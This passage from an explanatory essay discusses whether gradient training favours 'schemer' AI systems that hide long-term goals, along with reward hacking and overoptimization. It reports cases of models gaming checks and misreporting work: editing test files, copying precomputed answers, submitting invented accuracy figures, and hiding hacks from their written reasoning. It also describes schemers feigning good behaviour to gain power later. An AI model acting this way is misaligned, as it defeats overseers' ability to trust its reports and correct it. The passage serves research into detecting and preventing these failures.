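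"Networks prefer simple solutions" is therefore too vague to guide a design, but the more specific results suggest some practical steps. A team that switches optimizer to save time should repeat its tests of generalization, because equal training loss is no evidence of equal behaviour. The most useful tests use combinations left out of training, such as the unseen pairings and the skip of −2, since ordinary test data drawn from the same source as the training data may not show the difference. Designers who suspect a misleading shortcut can build examples in which the shortcut and the intended feature lead to different answers, as the Muon researchers did with their pixels.

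Designers can also adjust the bias. Activation functions other than ReLU are worth trying for tables and numerical predictions. If engineers know that certain inputs are irrelevant, they can freeze the weights attached to them. But in a mixed task that Zhang and Liu built, even removing all the inputs they had marked as irrelevant or misleading left the hardest part unsolved. If test accuracy depends on the scale of the starting weights, a higher learning rate with a penalty on large weights is a better remedy than longer training. For each of these adjustments, designers need to know the task well enough to have some idea whether the intended function is simpler or more complex than its rivals.

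## Inferring hidden goals from a preference for simplicity

Two systems can behave identically throughout training for different reasons. One might write good code because it aims at the reward, while another, called a schemer, might do so to stay in use until it can pursue a goal of its own. Both have the same loss, so which one training produces depends on the inductive bias of the training process. Some researchers argue that a bias towards simple solutions favours the schemer.

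The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger made this case in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) and concluded that schemers are the default outcome of machine learning. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, estimated a chance of about 25 per cent that using standard methods to train a goal-directed system somewhat more capable than humans would produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put the chance that scheming emerges on its own at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Much of the disagreement is about whether counting possible goals makes sense at all.

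### From good behaviour to a hidden goal

The argument has four premises:

1. Training produces a system that pursues goals and knows it is in training.
2. For such a system, doing well in training is a good way to gain influence later.
3. Almost any long-term goal therefore leads to good training behaviour, while other motives do so only if they closely match what training rewards.
4. Gradient training is more likely to reach a goal that is simple, or one of a large group of goals that would all do equally well.

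Suppose training rewards a system for collecting gold coins. In Carlsmith's version of the argument, a system that isn't scheming has to care about coins in the current task, about something that nearly always accompanies them, or about the reward. A schemer could care about paperclips, staples or happiness over all future time, since each of these gives it a reason to collect coins for now.

Behaving well during training may not help a schemer achieve its goal later. Training keeps adjusting the schemer's parameters after the scheming begins. Since its goal no longer affects its behaviour, training does nothing to preserve the goal, which may drift. The schemer also needs a realistic chance of gaining power while it still has the goal. If scheming is worthwhile only for a few unusually ambitious goals, there are far fewer schemers to count.

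To compare simplicity, Hubinger divides a trained system into a model of the world, a procedure for finding good plans, and a goal. The first two are much the same in any system that does well on hard tasks, so the difference in complexity comes from the goal. As the training objective becomes more complicated, a goal that matches it takes longer to describe, but the simplest long-term goal does not get any longer. Carlsmith doubts that the first two parts are equally complex, because a schemer may need extra parameters to reason about when to behave well.

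### A worked count

A standard way to account for both the number of goals and their simplicity is to give each goal a weight of 2^(−b), where b is the length of its description in bits. This weight is the chance that b fair coin flips would produce the description.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reward-seeking goal costs 20 bits and that 1,000 long-term goals cost 30 bits each. Each long-term goal has 1/1,024 of the weight of the reward-seeking one. Together they have 1,000/1,024 of it, so the two sides come out about even. Small changes upset the balance:

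| Number of long-term goals | Bits for each | Combined weight (reward-seeking goal = 1) | Chance of a schemer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 30 | 0.98 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 27 | 7.8 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 33 | 0.12 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 30 | 9.8 | 91% |
| 100 | 30 | 0.10 | 9% |

Counting goals and favoring simple ones amount to the same thing here. If 1,024 goals share their first 20 bits and differ only in the last ten, together they are as likely as a single 20-bit goal. A later reply under Belrose and Pope's essay makes this point with a program whose text ends at "the goal is" and which takes whatever random bits come next in memory as its goal. This program is shorter than one that names a particular goal.

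Nobody knows how many extra parameters a model needs to specify its goal, but Carlsmith tries to bound the number. A large language model has to represent concepts such as honesty whether or not it is a schemer, so it needs extra parameters only to select one of those concepts as its goal. Even if there were 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit label could pick one out. At one parameter per bit, that is at most 50 parameters in a model that may have a trillion.

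Whether 50 parameters is a small difference depends on why simplicity matters. If it matters only because spare parameters can be used to earn more reward, the difference is negligible, which is Carlsmith's view. If training weights solutions by 2^(−b), a difference of 50 bits changes a solution's weight by a factor of about a million billion. Carlsmith also points out an odd consequence of this weighting. If "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, a system trained entirely on gold coins should end up with that goal.

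Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version of the argument, which holds that many kinds of goal would lead to scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone gives a good reason to dismiss it. Exact counting could mislead, as it could with restaurants. A town may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but that ratio is little help in guessing where Bob ate if he prefers Mexican food.

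Carlsmith also shows that even if there were 2^100 schemer goals for every other goal, 100 training steps that each halved the possibilities would be enough to overcome that ratio, and large training runs have far more steps. But this works only if something in training distinguishes schemers from other systems, and reward alone cannot do that when both behave identically and earn the same reward.

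### The same count predicts overfitting

Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that fit the training data has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to new problems, yet networks do learn to add.

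Networks can also learn the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on held-out data. The resulting networks were near perfect on the training set and no better than chance on other data. Their parameters were often close to those of networks that generalize, but ordinary training avoided them. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would give every event a probability of one half.

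In the comments on the essay, Hubinger and John Wentworth defend a corrected count. The main reply is to count parameter settings instead of functions, since more settings compute a simple function than a complicated one.

The addition example can test this reply. Suppose a parameter setting is a string of 20,000 bits, and a rule for addition takes up 300 of them. The other 19,700 bits can have any value, so 2^19,700 settings add correctly. A network that memorizes has to store 992 answers at about 14.3 bits each, or roughly 14,200 bits. That leaves at most about 2^5,800 settings, however many different functions they compute. The settings that generalize therefore outnumber those that memorize by a factor of at least about 2^13,900, and each extra training example increases that factor.

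The string lengths are invented, but experiments are consistent with the general pattern. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) estimated how many parameter settings of a binary network produce each combination of training and test accuracy. Gradient training generalized better than a random choice among settings that fit the data, but this advantage usually shrank as the training set grew. Counting parameter settings therefore becomes a better guide to what training finds with more data.

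The reply therefore defeats the parody. The original argument also has an advantage over the parody. More training data rules out memorizers, because they have to store more with each new example, but it doesn't rule out schemers, because they can derive each answer from information about their training.

The argument still needs to show that more parameter settings encode schemers than encode reward-seekers or systems with the intended goal, and nobody has shown this. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) presents a way to estimate a related quantity, the chance that randomly drawn parameters would behave almost exactly like a given trained network. The method worked on a language model with 31 million parameters. The research group EleutherAI then tried using it to detect misaligned models, on the theory that small changes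 to the weights might affect behaviour more in a model engaged in deep strategy. On a benchmark called POSER, this did worse than the benchmark's own method, which alters the model's internal activity instead. Even a successful detector would have measured only individual models, but the argument needs a total over every possible schemer.

Belrose and Pope have another objection, which still applies if we count parameters instead of functions. The count assumes that a network has a slot for its goal, which training could fill with paperclips as easily as with honesty. They expect networks to learn a collection of context-dependent habits instead, which people later describe as a goal. A separate slot would be inefficient, because the system would have to retain knowledge that is useful for goals it doesn't have.

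They add that a system with an explicit objective need not produce cunning plans. In their example, a hospital program generates many surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it would probably pick one that exploits the classifier's mistakes, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. This example is a good reason to doubt the 30-bit goals in the table. It is a weaker reason when developers have trained a system to plan over months, because such a system needs some way to carry an aim from one situation to the next.

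### The cost of reasoning about a distant goal

Training may also favour speed, which seems to work against schemers. A system that cares directly about the task can start on it at once. A schemer first has to work out why good behaviour serves its long-term goal and check whether to defect yet. If it sabotages anything, it also has to hide the evidence.

Carlsmith roughly compares the extra computation a schemer needs with the parameters its simpler goal saves. If a model can perform 10,000 steps of computation in sequence on each input, and a schemer uses ten of them to decide to behave well, that decision takes 0.1 per cent of its computation. On a deliberately generous estimate, representing a concept like honesty takes a million parameters in a trillion-parameter model, so the schemer's simpler goal saves 0.0001 per cent of the parameters. The first percentage is a thousand times the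 second, and Carlsmith's best guess is that speed matters more than simplicity.

The comparison depends on how many parameters a given amount of computation is worth, which nobody has measured. It also depends on the architecture. The speed penalty is much smaller for a model that can do the extra reasoning in parallel with the task or store its decision in a memory. Carlsmith accepts that both effects could be too small to affect training. Under the 2^(−b) weighting, however, even a small penalty could matter. A speed penalty equivalent to three bits per long-term goal would cut the chance of a schemer in the worked example from 49 to 11 per cent.

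Hubinger agrees that schemers are slower but doubts that developers will favour speed, because larger models with more computation perform better. He cites an experiment on translation models of different sizes, in which the smallest models that fitted the training data perfectly did worst on new data. Carlsmith's report mentions the AI researcher Rohin Shah's reply that current large models don't fit their training data perfectly, so that result may not apply to them.

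Speed could also favour a patchwork of habits, each suited to one context. Mallen (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, notes that such a patchwork may be faster than either a schemer or a reward-seeker. Mallen also describes how simplicity could work against schemers. If a schemer only pursues reward in training, the parts of it that would act otherwise go unused, and the system would be simpler without them.

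### Whether the route matters

All these comparisons are between finished systems, as if training could reach any of them directly. This assumes what Hubinger calls low path dependence, where similar training runs reach essentially the same solution whatever happens early on. With high path dependence, the result depends on which solutions the system passes through.

Hubinger finds evidence for both. When researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT several times on the same data, the resulting models sometimes generalized very differently, and some reinforcement learning runs succeed or fail depending on the random seed. The evidence for the other side includes "grokking", in which a small network trained on arithmetic seems to learn little of use for a long time and then converges on exactly the right algorithm, and work by Chris Mingard and colleagues on the similarity between SGD and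 random sampling.

Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence. Carlsmith points out that the BERT results show only that the random starting weights matter, which is compatible with Mingard's findings because two random samples can also differ from each other. A separate question is whether training cannot reach some solutions because it must build a system gradually. Carlsmith guesses that the path does matter, and thinks schemers are more likely if it does.

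When the result of training depends on the path it takes, the argument for schemers relies much less on counting. In Hubinger's account, a system first picks up rough proxies for what training rewards, as when a game-playing agent learned to run right because the coin was always there. Later it learns about the world, including how its own training works. It then knows more about what training rewards than its proxies reflect, so training can improve its performance by making it act on that knowledge.

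Correcting every proxy would take many steps with diminishing returns. Training could instead make the system aim at its own understanding of the objective, but this is easy to get slightly wrong, as when a duckling follows the first thing it sees and it isn't its mother. Hubinger thinks turning the existing proxies into long-term goals is the shortest route. For example, a system with the long-term goal of getting coins has a reason to use everything it knows about training to do well. Its performance then no longer depends on what the goal is, so training does little to correct the goal.

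Carlsmith asks why training would not turn the system into a reward-seeker instead, since it already has the concept of reward. Hubinger thinks reward is complicated to specify, because it could mean a number in memory, the output of a formula or a person's approval. This ambiguity is a reason to expect errors, but it does not show that a schemer is closer than a reward-seeker. Each small change on the way to a schemer also has to improve performance, and a goal that extends only slightly beyond the current task may not be enough to motivate scheming.

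### From simple functions to simple goals

The argument about schemers depends on how short a goal's description is, given everything else the system has learned. The experiments on small networks mostly measured other kinds of simplicity, which can give different results. For example, parity has a short description, but it is complex when measured by sensitivity because flipping any input bit changes the output.

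Belrose and Pope argue that networks' bias towards low sensitivity makes schemers less likely, because a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could escape. But sensitivity is an average over inputs, so rare changes add very little to it. A function that outputs 1 only when 20 particular bits are all 1 has a sensitivity of about 0.00004, compared with 20 for the parity of the same bits. A system that defected only on a very rare combination of signs could therefore count as simple by this measure. The small-network results do not establish whether a bias towards low sensitivity makes schemers more or less likely.

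One experiment on actual goals, described in a comment on the essay, is more encouraging for designers. It followed up on the agent that ran to the right. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in a couple of per cent of training episodes, the agent learned to go for the coin, although many stranger goals would have fitted the same episodes. This is good evidence against predicting misalignment by simply counting the misaligned goals that fit the training data. It does not test scheming, because the agent was far too limited to reason about its own training.

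For large models, the closest recent work is on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a language model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The examples fit both a model that is bad in one area and a model that is bad in general, so which one training produces depends on inductive bias. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* that the general kind is easier to learn.

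Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether the route training takes affects the solution a model reaches. They varied the learning schedule to look for alternative solutions, but found no strong run that was better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss. This suggests low path dependence within a single round of fine-tuning. However, a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned its answers would be afterwards, so earlier training may matter more than the route taken during fine-tuning.

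These results may also be fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that narrow fine-tuning caused misalignment, which a few good examples then seemed to remove. Most of this quick recovery came from differences in response length. With lengths matched, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. If response length can change the result this much, the experiments are a poor way to estimate how many bits it takes to specify a character trait, let alone a hidden long-term goal.

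### What a builder would change

How much weight simplicity and speed should get in the counting argument depends on the architecture and optimizer, although the argument is stated without reference to either and so seems to apply to every gradient-trained learner. Muon lacks SGD's bias towards simple solutions, and a model with a memory can avoid much of the speed penalty. The training signal also matters. Hubinger guesses that training a model only to predict text will not produce a schemer, because prediction is a simple objective, and worries more about training on something as complicated as human approval.

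The practical advice depends mainly on whether the route training takes matters. If it does, developers should shape a system's goals before it understands that it is in training. At that stage a system with the wrong goal has no reason to hide it, so tests can expose the goal and training can correct it. This stage may be hard to identify, because a model trained on large amounts of text already knows a lot about machine learning, and developers may not be able to tell when it applies this knowledge to itself. Carlsmith also suggests training on shorter tasks, which are less likely to produce long-term goals.

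If the route training takes does not matter, later training would undo this early work, and developers would have to change the bias itself. They could put models under time pressure, limit their computation, or make them plan in readable text. All of these make scheming harder but could also make the system less capable. Adding more examples of good behaviour would not help, because a schemer would behave well on those too. Hubinger warns that retraining a model after catching it deceiving may only teach it to be more careful.

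How much performance to give up depends on the size of the gap. If schemers are ahead by 10 bits, Hubinger suggests that a modest measure such as combining several models might be enough. If they are ahead by 10,000 bits, developers might have to redesign training completely. Early tests and shorter tasks are reasonable precautions even without an estimate of the gap, since the possibility of a schemer is enough to justify them. A restriction on computation that greatly reduces performance is harder to justify, because no one yet knows whether schemers are ahead at all.

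## Training on an imperfect measure of what is wanted

Another worry about gradient-trained learners requires only a gap between what designers measure and what they want, whereas the argument about schemers requires a system that understands its own training. If training optimizes a proxy hard enough, the proxy score may keep rising while the outcome designers want gets worse. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on a reward by means its designers did not intend.

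The worry is that training will change a system in ways that raise the proxy but lower performance on the goal. We can prove mathematically that such changes exist for almost any proxy, but we need experiments to find out whether training will make them.

### When two rewards can disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its value J under a reward is the total reward it collects on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. Two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

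J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A pair of reward functions is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ strictly improves the score under the first and strictly worsens it under the second. A pair can be unhackable for uninteresting reasons, because one reward is trivial, giving every policy the same value, or because the two are equivalent, ranking all policies identically.

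Their main example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose its owner values the three rooms equally but rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom. If a policy is a list of rooms to clean, the reward and the owner's values form an unhackable pair, since no list earns more reward than another while being worse for the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the pair becomes hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms.

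Even the safe pair becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. One policy might always clean the kitchen and clean the attic nine times in ten. It earns a reward of 0.9 and is worth 1.9 to the owner. Another policy that always cleans only the attic earns a reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the reward but cuts the value to the owner by nearly half.

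The main theorem shows that this is typical. It applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to sets of policies that contain an open set, which means they include some policy along with every slight variation in its action probabilities. On such a set, any two rewards that are non-trivial and unhackable must be equivalent. This is because a policy's value is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward defines one direction of improvement in the space of these frequencies. If two rewards have different directions, some small change in the frequencies raises the value under one and lowers it under the other, and an open set includes policies that differ by that change.

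The set of all stochastic policies contains an open set, and so does the set of policies within some fixed margin of the highest possible reward. Considering only good policies therefore does not avoid the problem, but considering only a finite list of policies can. Skalse and colleagues show how to find, for any reward, a second reward that is unhackable with respect to the first without being trivial or equivalent to it. They gradually change the first reward until two policies tie, just before their ranking would reverse. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by requiring that the action frequencies of the listed policies not all lie on one line. The frequencies of just two policies always do, so a second reward can only rank the two as the first does, reverse their ranking or tie them.

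Neither case quite describes a neural network. Its parameters vary continuously, so its policies do not form a finite list. But a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so its policies need not contain an open set either. The same geometric argument still applies to the parameters themselves. At any setting of the parameters, the proxy and the goal each have a gradient. Unless one gradient is zero or both point in exactly the same direction, some small step raises the proxy and lowers the goal. Two measures that differ in substance are very unlikely to have gradients that point in the same direction everywhere.

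This is still a weak conclusion, because training follows the proxy's gradient rather than taking the most harmful step. A small step along that gradient also improves the goal as long as the angle between the proxy's gradient and the goal's is less than 90 degrees. A sensible proxy meets this condition at the start, which is why training on proxies works. Training starts to harm the goal only if it reaches a region where the angle is wider than 90 degrees, and the theorem does not establish whether it will.

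Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable pair of reward functions does not guarantee hacking. Their definition even counts disagreements about policies that training would never find, such as one by which a dishwashing robot leaves the dishes and solves climate change. They also mention earlier experiments in which Pan and colleagues built imperfect proxies by hand for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five.

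### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how well the intended goal is met as optimization continues. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and a language model then trains to score well on the reward model. Asking people to judge the results at every stage would have been expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels, optimized a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

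The researchers optimized the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model wrote n answers and the researchers kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they changed the model's parameters using PPO, a policy gradient method.

To measure how far either method had moved from the starting model, the researchers used the KL divergence. For each answer the optimized system gives, one takes the natural logarithm of how many times likelier that answer has become, and then averages over answers. For best-of-n the result is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

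best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

where α reflects the initial gain and β how quickly the proxy's errors erode it. The researchers found these formulas by trial and did not derive them, and the second cannot hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n formula did pass a real test, though. They chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

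With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives:

| d | KL divergence | Answers per prompt (n) | True score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | just under 148 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The true score peaks at d = α/2β, which is 2 here. By d = 3 it has fallen by a quarter, and by d = 4 the optimized system is no better than the original. With the same α and β, the curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), or about 20. This doesn't make reinforcement learning safer, because each method has its own values of α and β. In the experiments, reinforcement learning took more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the true score and to lower it again. The two methods looked much more similar when the researchers compared them at equal proxy scores.

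Larger proxy models and more comparisons both led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers tried only these two sizes, and they warned that the curves might not hold for systems that can manipulate the proxy on purpose.

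Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width. An answer that scores two points above average on the proxy then has an expected true quality one point above average. The real gain is half the apparent gain, but further optimization still improves quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any the reward model trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps.

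Later theory supports this explanation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, considered a simplified world in which true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the designer knows about them only through M comparisons. A policy with a KL divergence of at most K can then gain no more than

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. K limits how far the policy can move, and M limits how much anyone knows about where it should go. With σ and p both equal to 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 and a million allow 5.4. A thousandfold increase in data therefore raises the ceiling by only 38 per cent, and the KL divergence worth using rises from 7.6 to 14.5.

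This explains why the true reward has a ceiling, but not why it can fall. The proxy in their proof is the best possible estimate from the comparisons, and choosing answers by such an estimate never lowers the expected true reward. A real reward model can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar answers, which makes further optimization harmful. The researchers also tested how the best achievable score grows with data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of ln M fitted well, although a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy.

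The curve also appears in methods that train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for models trained on legal reasoning. The decline there came partly from a switch in the kind of output the model gave.

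### Over-optimization without gradients

Best-of-n sampling does not change the language model's parameters, so it does not fit the premise that a system was "trained by local search on a proxy loss", but it produces the same rise and fall. The experiment still involved gradients, because gradient descent had trained the reward model whose errors caused the decline. Other examples involve no gradients. Skalse and colleagues mention an electronic circuit, designed by simulated evolution, that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own oscillation, and universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes from evolutionary computing and treats badly specified objectives as one of its four main themes.

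The claim therefore belongs with the most general claims, those about any optimizer, because it requires only selection according to a proxy. Gradient training is one form of selection, though the gradient could still affect how much hacking occurs and what kind.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared search methods in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They took 32 sets of rules based on real regulations, removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes, and had a language model propose strategies that would score well under the old rules. Each method could generate the same number of strategies. Reinforcement learning rediscovered 61 per cent of the loopholes, best-of-n 54 per cent, and an evolutionary search over prompts 53 per cent. Reinforcement learning had a larger advantage when the aim was to push a single objective as far as possible. In a simulation of social-media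 engagement, it scored about 25 times as high as repeatedly prompting a model whose parameters were not updated.

Some evidence in the other direction comes from evolution strategies (ES), which change a network's parameters without backpropagation. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied them to language models with billions of parameters. At each step, the program makes 30 copies of the model, adds a little random noise to each copy's parameters, measures the rewards, and moves the original towards the copies that did best. In one task, the researchers rewarded a model for answers close in length to the shortest correct one, without checking whether the answers were correct.

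The researchers compared ES with GRPO, a policy gradient method that reinforces answers scoring above their group's average. GRPO needed a penalty on KL divergence. With a small penalty or none, the model sometimes learned to answer in short strings of nonsense symbols. ES achieved similar rewards with no penalty, and the researchers saw no reward hacking in any ES run.

Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that evolution strategies (ES) favour a region of good parameter settings over a single good point. Suppose a hack raises the reward by 10, but only within a band of parameter values 0.01 wide. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the hack adds at most about 0.04 to the average reward of the noisy copies, so it does little to move ES towards it. Averaging does not filter out a hack that works across a wide range of parameter values. Qiu and colleagues say that direct evidence for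 their explanation is still missing. One task with one obvious hack is also not enough to show that ES resists hacking in general.

ES resembles gradient training in that, on average, each step follows the slope of the reward after smoothing by the noise. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), a later comparison with GRPO, accurately describes ES as gradient-free, since nobody computes a gradient. It is best to treat ES as another optimizer with its own inductive bias. The circuit evolved by simulated evolution shows that random variation does not by itself prevent hacking.

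### Tests and rubrics as rewards

Developers now train many models on rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models take shortcuts on tasks like analysing log files or building a small prediction model. In one run, a model found a file of precomputed answers and copied them. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script, which never loaded the prediction model, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty file.

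R1-Zero took such shortcuts in 13.9 per cent of cases, compared with 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. The two models share an architecture and pretraining, but DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, while V3's later training relied mainly on examples. The gap appeared in all four families of tasks. This is good evidence that the training signal matters, but the models' training also differed in other ways, so Thaman treats the comparison as observational. Reinforcement learning does not always lead to high rates, since two Claude models whose training included it took no shortcuts on the standard tasks. But on harder versions, rates rose for every model, to 22.3 per cent for R1-Zero and between 1 and 2 per cent for the two Claude models.

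*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that separates the proxy from the goal exactly. A model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it can edit both the problem file and the test file. The proxy is whether the test passes, and the true reward is whether the expression solves the original problem. Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning on this proxy, only two learned to hack, while the other six got better at arithmetic.

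The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 15,599 worked solutions from a stronger model and repeated the training. Fewer than 200 of the solutions, about 1.2 per cent, were hacks. Two models that had not hacked before did so on more than 96 per cent of problems by the end of training, while Llama 3.1 8B still hardly ever hacked. In further experiments with a fixed number of examples, a larger share of hacks led to earlier hacking. The trained models also hacked more on other coding tasks.

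A policy gradient can reinforce only behaviour that the model sometimes produces, which would explain why so few examples mattered. If a model hacks once in a million answers and training samples 100,000 answers, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the sample contains no hacks to reward. If it hacks once in a hundred answers, the sample contains about 1,000 hacks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows how fast hacking can grow when it is common from the start. Before training with GRPO, an automatic checker accepted 69.5 per cent of a model's answers, and 30.5 per cent were correct. After only 320 sampled answers, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent, and 2.2 per cent were correct.

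Outside mathematics and programming, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that another model checks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates errors in checking the criteria from gaps in the criteria. The researchers trained models on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger models from different families judge the results. When a weak model checked the criteria during training, much of the improvement was missing from the stronger judges' scores. For example, the weak model gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion.

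A stronger checker greatly reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubric rewarded, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The judges were models too, so they may make some of the same mistakes as the checkers.

### Choosing when to stop and what to measure

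Over-optimization carries over to new systems more reliably than a bias towards simplicity does. It appears with best-of-n, PPO, GRPO and methods without a reward model. Almost all the measurements come from transformers, but the geometric argument for over-optimization does not rely on attention or on any particular architecture. Changing the training signal changes which hacks are available, such as padding an answer or editing a test.

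The location of the peak depends on the proxy, the amount of data and the method of optimization, so it does not generalize from one system to another. No theory predicts α and β for a new system. The general claim therefore gives designers reason to check for a decline, but they can't use it to predict when the decline will begin.

Early stopping is the simplest response. It requires a measure of the goal that training does not use, such as regular human ratings of a sample of answers. The timing does not need to be exact, because the curve is flat near its peak. In the worked example, any d between 1.5 and 2.5 (about 25 to 1,400 answers per prompt) gives at least 94 per cent of the best score.

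Designers can also retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons as the language model changes. If α and β stay the same in each round, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that k rounds add βd ln k to the true score. With β = 0.25 and d = 2, four rounds would raise the true score from 1.65 to 2.35. Retraining counteracts the cause of the decline by giving the reward model examples of answers that would otherwise be unfamiliar.

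Limiting the KL divergence is less effective than it sounds. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. A limit that suits one method may also be wrong for another, because KL divergence increases at different rates under different methods. Aouad and colleagues' result suggests raising the limit with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but it doesn't give the limit's value, because nobody knows p for a real dataset.

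A limit on KL divergence also restrains rare hacks much more than common ones. If a model already hacks in 1 per cent of its answers, hacking every time requires a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6, which a limit of 5 would allow. If the model starts at one in a million, hacking every time requires 13.8, which the limit rules out. But if all the permitted divergence went towards this one hack, the model could still hack in about 41 per cent of its answers.

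Designers therefore have reason to remove hacks from the examples that models train on before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues followed the common practice of keeping the solutions that passed the tests, which could not remove the hacks because hacks pass the tests by definition. Designers need a different check, such as comparing each solution with the original problem.

A better checker helps when the criteria are right, but with an incomplete rubric it still rewards wrong answers. Training directly on a model's written reasoning can also make hacking harder to notice. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small run of this kind of training. It cut hacking-related terms by 61 per cent, while the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

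The most specific advice for agents that use files and tools is to secure their environment. Thaman restricted access to files, protected the scoring code, verified each step and randomized intermediate results. Together these changes cut the average rate of shortcuts from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the success rate on the tasks barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. Of the individual measures, protecting the scoring code and checking outputs strictly helped most. Shortcuts became more common on harder tasks, so developers should repeat these tests on tasks as hard as those the system will do in actual use.

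## Does reward become the goal of a system trained on it?

A model that earns reward by editing a test file may have learned to aim at reward, or it may just have learned a habit of editing test files. Training reinforces both equally, but they could lead to very different behaviour once the system does work that nobody scores. People often assume the first. A standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", which easily leads people to expect the trained system to pursue that signal.

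The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against that step in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). The essay makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The weak claim is that reward updates the system, making some actions more likely in some situations, and need not correspond to anything the system aims at. The strong claim is a prediction that reward will not become the main goal of systems trained by deep reinforcement learning.

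### Reward as an update

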